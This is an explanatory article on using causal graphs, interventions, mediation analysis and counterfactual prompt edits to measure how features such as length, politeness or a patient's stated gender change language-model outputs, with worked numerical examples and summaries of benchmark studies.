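# Causal Graphs and Causal Inference for Explaining How Prompt Features Affect Language-Model Outputs

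## What does it mean for a prompt feature to cause an output?

A prompt is the text that a person or program sends to a language model. Prompt features are properties of that text, such as its length, its tone, the presence of worked examples, or the gender of a patient it describes. A causal explanation describes how the model's output would change if one of these features were different. Researchers who study prompt features borrow methods from causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with questions such as whether a drug cures a disease. A firm can use these methods to find out which of two prompt templates works better on its own tasks, and an auditor can use them to find out whether a medical system's advice changes with the patient's gender.

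A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) describe how a neural network takes the prompt and any output so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampler then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The program appends the token and repeats the cycle until the sampler draws a special token that ends the text. Because the model keeps no memory from one prompt to the next, once its weights (the numbers set in training) are frozen, it is a fixed function from a prompt to a probability distribution over output texts. Any answer a user sees is one draw from that distribution. Park and Zhou (2025), in *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces*, write the function as K(p, A), the probability that prompt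 p yields an output in the set A. The set can be defined by a property of the whole text, such as being about politics, which is usually of more interest than a single token.

A small change to a prompt can change the output. Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Causality for Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o "what is the bird's nest?" and got an answer about the National Stadium in Beijing. When they capitalized the first letter, the answer was about the structures that birds build. One answer to each version is not enough to tell how far the underlying probabilities differ, but the example shows the kind of dependence that causal explanations are meant to measure.

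### Observing a feature and setting it

Suppose a company keeps a log of prompts with a score for each answer, and the longer prompts have worse scores. This correlation doesn't show whether making a given prompt longer would lower its score. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models*, describe one reason. Hard tasks bring low scores whatever the prompt, and they also lead users to write more complex prompts, so in a statistical model fitted to such a log, complex prompts may appear to cause low scores.

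Answering the second question requires changing the length. Ji, Ma and colleagues (2023) did this in a small pilot in *Benchmarking and Explaining Large Language Model-based Code Generation*. They had ChatGPT rewrite programming problems to be longer or shorter while keeping the meaning, and then generated code from each version. The longer versions raised the share of programs that passed their tests by about one percentage point, and the shorter versions lowered it by about 0.3 points. These differences are tiny, but they followed from a deliberate change.

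An intervention is the act of setting a feature to a chosen value. The notation do(X = x), due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, separates it from merely observing that X has the value x. Let X be 1 for a long prompt and 0 for a short one, and let Y be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Each question then has two potential outcomes: Y(1), the result with the long prompt, and Y(0), the result with the short one. The average effect over a stated set of prompts is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0), or

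E[Y | do(X=1)] − E[Y | do(X=0)]

where E stands for the mean. The raw gap in the log is E[Y | X=1] − E[Y | X=0], which the statistician Paul Holland named the prima facie causal effect in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). The two expressions look nearly alike. The first compares the same questions under two conditions, while the second compares the questions that happened to get long prompts with the questions that happened to get short ones.

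Holland insisted that an effect is always relative to an alternative. The claim "politeness raises accuracy" is incomplete until we know whether the comparison is with a neutral prompt or a rude one. The effect also depends on which prompts are included in the average, so researchers often report a conditional effect, which is the average effect within a subgroup. Park and Zhou give the example of an instruction to answer in a politically neutral tone, which makes a marked difference when the rest of the prompt is about politics and little or none otherwise. Averaged over everything users ask, its effect would look close to zero.

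### A worked example of confounding

In a hypothetical example, users send a model a hundred questions with short prompts and another hundred with long prompts, but they tend to write long prompts for hard questions.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 80 questions, 90% correct | 20 questions, 40% correct | 80% correct |
| Long prompts | 20 questions, 95% correct | 80 questions, 50% correct | 59% correct |

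Long prompts score 21 points lower overall but higher on both the easy and the hard questions. Difficulty is a confounder, a variable that influences both the feature and the outcome and so distorts their association. Comparing the two kinds of prompt on the same mix of questions removes the distortion. If half the questions are easy and half are hard, short prompts score (90 + 40) / 2 = 65% and long prompts score (95 + 50) / 2 = 72.5%, so making the prompt longer raises the score by 7.5 points.

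The raw gap is negative because the questions that got long prompts were harder. On those hundred questions, length helped by 5 points on the 20 easy ones and by 10 on the 80 hard ones, an average of 9. With short prompts, the same hundred questions would have scored only 50%, whereas the questions that did get short prompts scored 80%. This 30-point difference has nothing to do with length, and subtracting it from the 9-point average effect gives the raw gap of −21. Holland derives the same kind of split for the simpler case in which the effect is equal for every unit.

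The figure of 7.5 assumes an equal mix of easy and hard questions. If four questions in five were easy, the average effect would be 6 points, and if four in five were hard, it would be 9. The figure also assumes that within each column the long and short prompts went to comparable questions. If the hardest questions in the hard column drew the long prompts, 10 points understates the gain. If experienced users write long prompts and also pose clearer questions, 10 points may instead overstate it. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, call this assumption conditional ignorability, meaning that the choice of treatment is independent of the potential outcomes given the variables the analyst has recorded. They also require positivity, which here means that both lengths have some chance of occurring at each level of difficulty. An analyst cannot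 confirm from the log alone that no confounder has been overlooked, even with more elaborate adjustment methods.

A formula can also predict an output accurately while omitting one of its causes. Ji and colleagues construct a small example in which difficulty determines prompt quality, and the two together determine code quality. A formula that uses difficulty alone then predicts code quality perfectly, apart from random noise, even though the example is built so that prompt quality also has an effect.

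A causal graph represents such assumptions as a diagram in which arrows mark direct causal influence. The graph for the example has three arrows: difficulty → length, difficulty → correctness, and length → correctness. Researchers usually draw an arrow wherever they cannot rule out an influence, so omitting an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one, as Feder and colleagues point out. Intervening on length deletes the arrow from difficulty to length, because the experimenter now sets the length regardless of the question's difficulty.

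A different graph would call for a different analysis. Suppose the longer prompt asks the model to write out its working, and the written working improves the answers. The amount of working is then a mediator, a variable through which a feature affects the outcome. Comparing only answers with equal amounts of working would remove part of the effect being measured, whereas comparing only questions of equal difficulty removes a distortion. The correlations among the three variables can look identical in both situations, so the analyst needs to know which way the arrows run to decide what to hold fixed.

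A structural causal model adds a rule to the graph for each variable, which computes the variable from its direct causes and random noise. *Large Language Models and Causal Inference in Collaboration* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the general form as Xᵢ = fᵢ(direct causes of Xᵢ, εᵢ), where εᵢ is the noise. In the example, one rule would compute length from difficulty and noise, and another would compute correctness from length, difficulty and noise. Setting do(length = long) replaces the first rule with a constant and leaves the second unchanged.

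### Running the same model twice

In most sciences nobody ever sees both potential outcomes, which Holland called the fundamental problem of causal inference. A pupil who has spent a year on a new arithmetic programme cannot also have spent that year on the old one. Medical trials compare groups of patients for the same reason. Holland contrasted the pupil with a light switch. Most people would flick it both ways and believe that they had seen both outcomes. This belief assumes that the response does not depend on when the test takes place (temporal stability) and that the first test leaves no trace that could alter the second (causal transience).

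A frozen language model meets both conditions about as well as anything does. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) relies on them in an experiment that classified prompts as polite or non-polite, wrote the opposite version of each, sent both versions to GPT-4-Turbo and compared the lengths of the replies. In one of their data sets, Chen and colleagues ran 201 different prompts on each of 185 mathematics questions, producing 37,185 scored answers. The medical equivalent would be to give every patient each of 201 drugs, always starting from the same state of health. Since every prompt was run on every question, differences in question difficulty cannot confound the comparison. The conditions fail for some products built around models. A chatbot that stores memories between conversations violates transience, and a supplier who quietly replaces the model behind a product name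 violates stability.

Outputs still vary randomly between runs, so the effect of a prompt feature is a difference between two distributions, and a single run of each version compares only one draw from each. If a model answers correctly 60% of the time with one prompt and 70% of the time with another, a single pair of independent runs will show the worse prompt doing better 18% of the time and no difference 54% of the time. Even with a hundred runs of each, the standard error of the estimated difference is nearly 7 percentage points, when the true difference is 10. More runs reduce this error. They cost money but require no assumptions about confounders.

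Explaining one particular answer is harder than measuring an effect on probabilities. Chatzi and colleagues imagine a model that has just replied that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea, and ask what it would have written had it chosen purple. Swapping the word and running the model again is an intervention, but the new run samples afresh and may produce a very different reply. A counterfactual, in the strict sense, also keeps the random noise of the original run. Their structural causal model represents that noise as independent random numbers. At each step, the sampler adds one to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the largest sum. When the same numbers are reused with the word "purple", the reply in their illustration keeps its structure but mentions lavender. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) applies the same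 rule to existing text and infers the noise from it.

Sampling rules that yield exactly the same probabilities can yield different counterfactuals, so we cannot tell from the outputs alone which rule is right. Anyone with access to the model can test whether a prompt raises the chance of a correct answer by 10 points. But whether a particular answer would have been correct with the other prompt depends on how the sampler turns noise into words, unless the probabilities are 0 or 1.

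### From a change of text to a feature

Everything so far applies to changes of text. The effect of replacing prompt A with prompt B is the difference between the model's output distributions under the two prompts, a definite quantity that we can estimate precisely with enough runs. But few people care about A and B themselves. They want to know the effect of a feature such as politeness or the patient's gender, and the intervention do(politeness = 1) doesn't specify which text to give the model.

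*Compared to What?* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a patient's gender. An experimenter who changes it has to put the new value into words, which could be a line reading "patient gender: female", the word "woman", pronouns or a first name. Each choice produces a different prompt and possibly a different effect, so "the effect of gender" has no unique answer until the experimenter fixes the wording. Feder and colleagues call the general condition consistency, meaning that each unit must have a single potential outcome at each level of the treatment. They give the example of an online forum that studies whether a female icon beside a post changes the number of likes. If red and blue versions of the icon have different effects and nobody has recorded the colour, the effect of "the female icon" is ambiguous, even if the forum randomises who gets the icon.

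Sometimes the feature itself is ambiguous. An editor turning an American text into a British one will certainly change "colors" to "colours". Feder and colleagues observe that whether "congress" should also become "parliament" depends on whether the locale includes the subject matter. No experiment can settle that, because it depends on how we define "locale".

*Compared to What?* lists three remedies from the statistical literature. Researchers can narrow the intervention until the remaining differences in wording don't matter, test many wordings and show that the effect is stable across them, or establish conditions under which an average over the wordings is meaningful. An average depends on how the wordings are weighted. Suppose adding "please" raises accuracy by 4 points and adding a long courteous preamble lowers it by 2. If the two count equally, the average effect is a gain of 1 point.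 If they are weighted by use and nine in ten polite users just write "please", it is a gain of 3.4. Both figures are correct, but they answer different questions, so a report that omits the weights leaves the effect only partly defined. Averaging also doesn't fix bundled edits, in which the new wording changes other properties of the text, such as its length, along with the intended feature.

Holland held that a student's gender could not be a cause of a test score in his sense, because nobody could have exposed the same student to the other value. But anyone can easily change the gender stated in a prompt. If the prompt describes a patient, this experiment measures how the model responds to the description, and it is not evidence about how gender affects patients' health.

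### Correlations, attention weights and internal mechanisms

Several other quantities are treated as explanations of a model's output, though they measure different things. Correlation is the most familiar, and *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) followed one with an intervention. In a Qwen model, a measurement of internal activity correlated with a measure of the contrast between prompts, at 0.33 on mathematics problems and 0.53 on health questions. The researchers then intervened on the internal activity. Their criteria, fixed beforehand, required a positive effect in both subjects, and the estimates were −0.004 for mathematics and 0.00004 for health. The sample was modest, at 82 base prompts, but the intervention did not support the causal explanation that the correlations suggested.

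Attention weights govern how much each earlier token contributes while the network processes the current one, but they may not show which words mattered to the output. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) recounts the dispute over this. Jain and Wallace found that altering the attention weights of text classifiers often hardly changed the predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that this did not wholly rule out an explanatory role for the weights. A direct test has to change the weights and observe the model's behaviour. The 2026 paper reports such a test on models that generate text, which confirmed that between 16% and 24% of the attention had shifted and then checked whether the output changed in the predicted direction.

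Attention weights can still be useful as evidence. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes a method that learns to predict from attention weights how an output would change if someone deleted a given piece of the input. The deletion defines the causal effect, and the weights provide an imperfect estimate of it. The method performs about as well as one that uses much more computation to carry out new deletions for every example. However, the paper notes that the weights capture the effect of removing one piece at a time and miss cases in which two pieces matter only together.

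Explanations of a model's internal computation are also causal, but they use different variables. Liu and colleagues sort causal research on explaining language models into work that intervenes on prompts, work that intervenes on internal components, and work that abstracts the model's mechanism into a causal graph. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) belongs with the work on internal components. The paper adds a chosen vector to the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and checks whether the final answer becomes more or less accurate. In the paper's notation, this is also a do-operation, but on an activation instead of a piece of text in the prompt.

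Neither kind of result implies the other. Two models could each gain 7.5 points from longer prompts through quite different computations, and knowing that a certain activation matters does not reveal which wording would change it. Editing activations also requires access to the network's internals, while a prompt experiment needs only inputs and outputs. Chen and colleagues use only prompt experiments because businesses mostly use proprietary models whose weights they cannot inspect.

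## How is a prompt turned into variables in a causal graph?

To represent a prompt in a causal graph, researchers first choose which properties of the text to treat as variables and how to assign values to them. These choices determine which interventions the graph can describe and how much we can trust that a variable measures what its name suggests.

### Flags, counts, scores and embeddings

The simplest variable is a flag, which is 1 if the experimenter made a certain change to the prompt and 0 otherwise. In their work on code generation, Ji and colleagues used twelve flags, each recording whether ChatGPT received a particular instruction, role or scenario when it rewrote a programming problem. The experimenter controls a flag completely, so do(flag = 1) is an intervention they can carry out. But a flag doesn't record how the text changed. The flag "Long", for example, stands for an instruction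 to make the explanation longer, clearer and more detailed, and ChatGPT may follow it well for one problem and badly for the next. The measured effect is therefore the effect of giving that instruction to that rewriter. The number of possible flags also grows quickly. Ji and colleagues wrote 22 rewriting options, which combine into more than a hundred, and kept only twelve because testing all the combinations was impractical.

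A program can instead measure the text itself. Ji and colleagues computed 255 linguistic features of each prompt, such as the number of nouns, the familiarity of the words and the average height of the tree that represents a sentence's grammar. The same text always yields the same numbers, which leaves little to dispute. Together with the twelve flags and ten measures of code quality, these features made 277 variables, too many for learning a graph. The researchers dropped linguistic features that showed no correlation, then removed nodes without arrows, which left graphs of 45 to 50 nodes. A missing correlation usually means there is no causal link, but this screening can discard a real cause. For example, if longer sentences help by adding detail and do equal harm by obscuring the question, the two effects cancel. Counts are also hard to change in isolation, because adding five nouns to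 a prompt changes other features too.

Clarity and politeness are hard to count, so researchers often have another model rate them. In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) had GPT-4o score prompts from 1 to 10 on twelve features, then compared the scores with simple text statistics. Only 7 of the 19 correlations they expected appeared, even though a correlation of just over 0.10 was enough to count. The score for metacognition (prompting the model to monitor its own reasoning) correlated well with the density of words about thinking, at 0.69. The score for "intrinsic load" (the core complexity of the task) had a correlation of 0.57 with word count. Gong and Wen count this as a successful check, and complex tasks may take more words to describe. But if GPT-4o tends to rate long prompts as complex, the apparent effect of complexity is partly an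 effect of length. Gong and Wen call the validity of their scores partial, and they repeated the analysis with features computed directly from the text. They also reduced each score to whether an edit had raised it, so a move from 3 to 4 counts the same as a move from 3 to 9.

With embeddings, researchers don't have to name features in advance. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Chen and colleagues turned each prompt into 768 numbers, then reduced these to between 10 and 30 components with a standard method that keeps the combinations along which the prompts vary most. They assumed that, for a given question, the score changes in proportion to each component. They found that the components correspond to recognisable patterns, such as how strict the constraints are. However, no edit to a prompt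 corresponds to raising one component by one unit while leaving the others unchanged.

The compressed description also predicted little. Chen and colleagues tested whether their estimates ranked unseen cases correctly, using a measure of rank agreement that runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no agreement. The scores were 0.06 for mathematics, 0.13 for charts and 0.15 for data analysis. Without ties, a score of 0.06 would mean that 53% of pairs were in the right order. A comparison model without the causal adjustment did slightly worse on all three tasks. Some of the weakness may come from random variation in the answers, which no description of the prompt could predict.

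### What the arrows stand for

*LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three uses of causal graphs in research on language models. The distinction explains why the same patient's headache can appear in two causal graphs with arrows pointing in opposite directions.

In some graphs, the nodes are components inside the network, such as neurons or attention heads, which move information between tokens. Researchers include only the components they think produce a particular behaviour. An arrow from one component to another means that changing the activity of the first would change the activity of the second.

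Other graphs run from concepts to text to prediction, and a researcher or domain expert usually draws them in advance. Suppose a model must diagnose migraine, sinusitis or influenza from a patient's description of their symptoms. The arrow from headache to text means that having a headache affects what the patient writes. An arrow from migraine to headache would be a claim about medicine. Only the last arrow, from the text to the prediction, concerns the language model. Analysts use such a graph to decide what to hold fixed when estimating a concept's effect. The benchmark LIBERTy generates its patient descriptions from a graph of this kind.

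Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues build graphs that run from text to perceived concepts to prediction. In these graphs, the headache node records which of the three diagnoses the model takes the headache to support, so it has eight possible values, from none of the diagnoses to all of them. An arrow from headache to sensitivity to light means that the model's interpretation of the headache influences its interpretation of the sensitivity to light, regardless of how the two symptoms are related in real patients. The researchers learn these arrows from data and use the finished graph as the explanation.

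Some of the graph's structure is fixed beforehand. The text has no incoming arrows, the prediction has no outgoing ones, and the text can affect the prediction only through the listed concepts. If the model also reacted to the length of the description, the graph would omit that influence. An experimenter who works only with prompts cannot directly set how the model perceives a concept, and can only rewrite the text and check whether the model's reading has changed.

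Ji and colleagues' graph, which runs from rewriting instructions through wording to code, only partly fits this scheme. It is learned from data, but its middle nodes are measured properties of the text, not concepts that the model identifies.

### When adding examples also adds length

Suppose someone wants to know whether worked examples help a model answer correctly. Examples also make the prompt longer, so the graph has three arrows: examples → length, length → correctness, and examples → correctness. In the hypothetical figures below, the original prompt has 400 words and the examples add 200.

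| | 400 words in total | 600 words in total |
|---|---|---|
| Without examples | 60% correct | 52% correct |
| With examples | 70% correct | 67% correct |

Pasting the examples into the prompt raises the score from 60% to 67%. This 7-point gain is the total effect of adding the examples, including any effect of the extra length. A direct effect leaves out the influence that passes through a mediator, in this case length. To measure it at 400 words, the experimenter cuts 200 words of background to make room for the examples, and the gain is 10 points. To measure it at 600 words, the experimenter adds 200 words of background to the prompt without examples, and the gain is 15 points.

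The total effect is the right figure for a user deciding whether to paste in the examples. The direct effect at a given length is more useful for deciding how to fill a prompt with a fixed word limit. An analyst who adjusts for length out of habit will report 10 or 15 points and overstate what that first user gains.

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, gives the general definitions. Let X be 1 with examples and 0 without, and let L be the length. The total effect is the ordinary average effect of X, with length left free to change. The controlled direct effect sets the length to the same value l in both conditions:

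E[Y | do(X=1, L=l)] − E[Y | do(X=0, L=l)]

The natural direct effect instead holds each prompt at the length it would have without examples. In the table, every prompt starts at 400 words, so the natural direct effect equals the controlled direct effect at 400 words. The two could differ if the original prompts varied in length, because the controlled effect sets every prompt to the same length.

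Pearl illustrates the difference between controlled and natural direct effects with a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may alter how well the drug works. Doctors deciding whether to encourage aspirin need the controlled direct effect at different aspirin doses. A manufacturer hoping to remove the headaches needs the natural direct effect, because patients would then return to their usual aspirin habits. If a patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the drug works only with aspirin, the natural direct effect is zero but the controlled direct effect with aspirin is not.

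An indirect effect is the part that passes through the mediator. In the table, lengthening the prompt as much as the examples would, but without adding them, changes accuracy by −8 points. The direct effect of 10 and the indirect effect of −8 add up to 2, not to the total effect of 7, because the extra length lowers accuracy by 8 points without examples but by only 3 with them. The direct and indirect effects are sure to add up to the total only when the effects are linear, and there is no reason to expect that of a language model.

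Natural effects require both potential outcomes for the same unit, and a frozen language model can supply both. *KisMATH* (2025) treats a model's written reasoning as a mediator between the question and the answer. An experimenter could save the reasoning from the original question, attach it to an altered question and see whether the answer still changes.

### Features tied by definition

The arrow from examples to length is a little odd because the words in the examples count toward the prompt's length by definition. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) discusses the same problem with cholesterol. If total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, nobody can set LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and the total to 180. Standard causal models assume that variables can be set to any combination of values, so they cannot contain all three.

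Beckers and colleagues add constraints to the models to rule out the impossible combinations. They also let an intervention disconnect a variable from the rule that normally determines it, so that the variable can adjust when another one changes. A statement about an intervention is then true only if it holds in every arrangement that the constraints and the remaining rules permit. For example, lengthening the prompt in the table from 400 to 600 words lowers accuracy to 52% if the added words are background, but raises it to 67% if they are examples. The claim that lengthening the prompt lowers accuracy is therefore false, and so is the claim that it raises accuracy. The intervention do(length = 600), like do(politeness = 1), is ambiguous until someone specifies the words.

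*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) describes experiments that assigned patients to diets meant to raise or lower total cholesterol. Some found that higher cholesterol increased heart disease, and others found that it reduced it. Total cholesterol includes both LDL, which is harmful, and HDL, which is protective, so a diet can raise the total by raising either one. The results conflicted because "raise total cholesterol" covered different treatments. Two studies of "longer prompts" could conflict in the same way if one added examples and the other added irrelevant background.

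The solution for length is to use its parts as variables and leave out the total, or at least to report which part changed. The same problem arises with linguistic features such as word count, sentence count and average sentence length, which cannot all vary freely because any two determine the third. They will be strongly related in almost any data, so a method that learns causal arrows from such relations may draw one between them when the relation comes only from how they are defined.

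### Arithmetic word problems as a worked case

Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning*, built an early and unusually explicit graph of this kind. They started from math word problems, such as finding how many trees Mark will have if he has 12 in his backyard and plants 13 more. They split each problem into its numbers and a template, then split the template into the arithmetic operations it implies and the remaining wording. The numbers and operations determine the correct result, which is 25 in this example. The last node in the graph is the model's answer.

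In Stolfo and colleagues' graph, a model that reasons properly has an arrow from the correct result to its answer. The correct result doesn't appear in the prompt, so this arrow means that the model's answer changes with the correct result, however the model arrives at it. Two other arrows, from the wording and from the numbers to the answer, represent influences that should not exist. For instance, a model might favour certain answers because it has often seen a number such as 100 in its training data. They base this standard of proper reasoning on a simple picture of how people might solve such problems, and they don't claim to know how people actually do it.

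The correct result is tied by definition to the numbers and the operations, so nobody can change it alone. But it is possible to change the numbers and keep the result, since 10 and 15 also make 25. This gives a way to separate the effects. For the total effect of the numbers, the researchers drew new numbers freely and recorded how much the model's output changed. For the direct effect, they drew only new numbers that gave the same result:

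Total effect = average of δ(P, P′), with new numbers drawn from P(N)

Direct effect = average of δ(P, P′), with new numbers drawn from P(N | G)

Here N is the numbers, G is the correct result, P and P′ are the model's probabilities for each possible answer before and after the change, and δ measures the distance between P and P′. The simplest δ is 1 if the most probable answer changed and 0 otherwise. A perfect solver would have a direct effect of 0 and a total effect close to 1. A model that answered at random would have high values for both, so the gap between them is more informative than either alone.

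They treated wording in a similar way. Replacing a template with another that implies the same operations gives the direct effect of wording, and replacing it with one that implies different operations gives the total effect of the template. They could not isolate the effect of the operations, because changing an operation requires changing some words. Comparing the two template effects gives only a rough indication of that effect.

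The tests used 437 templates with two numbers and 307 with three, and covered thirteen GPT models, from small versions of GPT-2 to GPT-3 Davinci. Among models without instruction tuning (extra training to follow instructions), larger ones were more sensitive to the correct result but not more robust. In the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, the total effect of the numbers was a thousand times the direct effect when δ measured the relative change in the probability of the correct result. Yet the model's most probable answer changed almost as often when the correct result stayed the same as when it changed. The Davinci models did far better on problems with two numbers. For Davinci-003, the direct and total effects differed by 84% for numbers and by 76% for wording.

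This improvement did not carry over to three-number problems, where Davinci-003 changed its answer after 87% of the changes that left the correct result the same, compared with 17% on two-number problems. Stolfo and colleagues also tested three sizes of LLaMA and found that the gap between total and direct effects grew with size. Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of the smallest of the three, had a gap of 9.5%, compared with 9.0% for the original, so this kind of instruction tuning made little difference.

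These figures describe models that had to produce a number immediately, without writing out their working, because the researchers read the probabilities of the next token. The 87% is therefore a poor guide to models that reason in writing before they answer. The problems used whole numbers up to 300, and the models may have seen some of the problems in training. Some of the GPT-3 values are approximations because access to the model was limited. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (Jin, 2024), a doctoral thesis, reprints the study with its GPT-3-era results, and no one appears to have published a repetition of the full method on newer models.

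The closest later work measures whether accuracy falls on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that takes 100 school mathematics questions and makes 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. The new numbers generally change the correct result too, so the benchmark does not isolate the direct effect that Stolfo and colleagues measured. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) tested more recent models on GSM-Symbolic and found that all of them lost accuracy. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) used 1,000 of the benchmark's problems to compare written reasoning with two methods in which the model writes and runs code. Accuracy fell least with written reasoning, but the differences between the methods were not statistically significant.

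Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, cast doubt on the size of the original effect. They retested 20 of the open models from the first GSM-Symbolic study, using a statistical model that allows for some questions being harder than others, and found a significant change in only 8. The new numbers also tended to be larger than the old ones, which makes the arithmetic harder, and adjusting for this explained the significance in half of those 8. The benchmark's designers meant to change the numbers without changing the difficulty, but a graph with a single node for "numbers" would have hidden the change in their size.

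## How is an effect measured by editing the prompt?

The most direct way to measure the effect of a prompt feature is to change the feature and run the model again. Researchers do this with edited pairs, each made up of an original prompt and a copy in which they have changed one feature.

Suppose a clinic uses a language model to decide whether a patient who messages it needs a same-day appointment. The model answers yes or no, and an auditor wants to know whether the patient's gender affects the answer. The auditor first chooses the contrast (a woman instead of a man) and the set of prompts, such as a random sample of 50 messages that male patients sent last year. Some messages, such as one about a prostate operation, make no sense for a woman. If the auditor leaves these out, the result applies only to the remaining kinds of message.

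The auditor then writes the second version of each message and runs both versions several times with the same model, instructions and sampling settings. The estimated average effect is

(1/n) Σᵢ (share of "yes" for edited message i − share of "yes" for original message i)

where n is the number of messages. A standard error shows how far this estimate might be from the true average. A careful auditor would also run a paraphrase of each message as a baseline edit, since any rewording may change some answers. Detecting interactions takes a different design, which varies several features together.

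### Four ways to make the second version

Filling a template gives the tightest control because the experimenter knows exactly which words differ. The experimenter writes a text with a gap, and a program inserts one value or another, as Stolfo and colleagues did with the numbers in word problems. This can produce thousands of pairs, but the results cover only the kinds of text for which somebody wrote a template. Swapping keywords in real messages covers more kinds of text but is prone to errors. For example, a program that turns female patients into male ones has to work out whether each "her" should become "him" or "his".

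People can rewrite real texts without such mistakes, but this is slow and expensive. For CEBaB, a 2022 benchmark by Abraham and colleagues, annotators edited restaurant reviews to change one concept at a time (food, service, ambiance or noise).

A language model can make the same kind of edit in seconds. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) prompted ChatGPT to change one concept and hold specified others fixed. Writing that prompt requires a causal graph. In one of their examples, a patient reports a cough, a sore throat and a loss of taste, and the cough may be causing the sore throat. To measure the direct effect of the cough, they asked GPT-4 to make it milder and leave the sore throat unchanged. To measure the total effect, they told GPT-4 that the cough could influence the sore throat. The sore throat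 became milder in one of the resulting versions and stayed much the same in another. The measured total effect therefore depends partly on GPT-4's predictions about how one symptom affects another.

In matching, the researcher searches existing texts for one that has the other value of the concept and is otherwise similar, instead of writing a new one. Gat and colleagues give the example of a review that praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter. A match might praise the atmosphere, the pizza and the service. The two reviews agree about the food and the ambiance and disagree about the service, as intended, but they also differ in their dishes and wording. Because nobody has intervened on either text, a matched comparison is as vulnerable to overlooked confounders as a comparison of prompts from a log.

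### Testing rewriting against matching

Gat and colleagues compared the last two approaches against CEBaB's human edits. They studied five models that predicted a review's rating from one to five stars. Three were small networks trained for the task, and two were Llama 2 chat models. The reference effect was the change in a model's probabilities for the five ratings when the human-edited review replaced the original. They replaced the human edit with a version from ChatGPT, from T5 (a much smaller model that they trained on human edits) or from a matching method, and measured how far the new estimate was from the reference. The error in the table averages three measures of this distance over the five models and 24 changes of concept, with 0 meaning perfect agreement.

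| Source of the second version | Error with one version | Error with ten versions | Time for 100 reviews, one version each |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 | 84 seconds |
| ChatGPT, shown three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 | 252 seconds |
| ChatGPT, no examples | 0.32 | 0.29 | 245 seconds |
| Best matching method | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.27 seconds |

Rewriting was clearly more accurate, but matching was about 900 times faster than rewriting with ChatGPT. The best matching method compared reviews using an embedding that Gat and colleagues had trained partly on ChatGPT's edits, so it needed ChatGPT only during preparation. Its main weakness was the limited supply of reviews to match, and its error fell to 0.09 when the researchers added the human-edited versions to the candidates.

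Averaging over ten versions helped every method. Even for reviews picked at random from those with the desired value of the concept, the error fell from 0.66 with one review to 0.54 with ten, which is almost as good as the best single match. The study used GPT-3.5 Turbo as its main rewriter, so the exact errors and times are now mostly of historical interest.

A later benchmark reversed the ranking. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write each text from a list of concept values, a template and a profile of the author. To make the reference version, they changed one concept, updated any concepts it influences in their structural causal model, and had GPT-4o write the text again with the same template and profile. Against these references, the best matching method had an error of 0.34, compared with 0.55 for rewriting by Gemini 1.5 Pro.

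Toker and colleagues argue that language models scored well on CEBaB by imitating human editors, who also change as little as possible. The gap in error between matching and rewriting also depends on which models are being explained. The best matching method compared texts using a DeBERTa network trained on the same prediction task as some of the models under study. When the model under study was also a DeBERTa network trained on that task, matching had an error of 0.16, against 0.50 for rewriting. For GPT-4o, which had no such training, the errors were 0.48 and 0.58.

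The two benchmarks also define the effect differently. A minimal edit is the right intervention if the clinic's auditor wants to know how the stated gender affects the model's output when the rest of the message stays the same. But if the auditor wants to know how the model would respond to messages that women actually write, other parts of the text should change too, and a minimal edit will miss their influence.

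### Measuring the change in the output

The auditor also has to choose how to measure the change in the output. The table shows three hypothetical messages and the model's probability of answering yes to each version.

| | P(yes), original | P(yes), edited | Does the most probable answer change? | Change in probability | Change in log-odds | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
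| Message 1 | 0.95 | 0.85 | No | −0.10 | −1.21 | 0.021 |
| Message 2 | 0.52 | 0.48 | Yes | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.001 |
| Message 3 | 0.30 | 0.40 | No | +0.10 | +0.44 | 0.008 |
| Average | | | 1 in 3 | −0.013 | −0.31 | 0.010 |

The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the answer changes, here one in three. It counts message 2, where the probability fell by 4 points, but not message 1, where it fell by 10 points, from 0.95 to 0.85, because both values are above one half. *Compared to What?* uses the same fall to illustrate this loss of information, which also makes real effects harder to detect.

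These flips are changes in the model's most probable answer. If the auditor samples answers instead, running each version of message 1 once will give different answers 18.5% of the time. But two runs of the original message would themselves differ 9.5% of the time, so a flip rate based on sampled answers mixes the effect of the edit with random variation.

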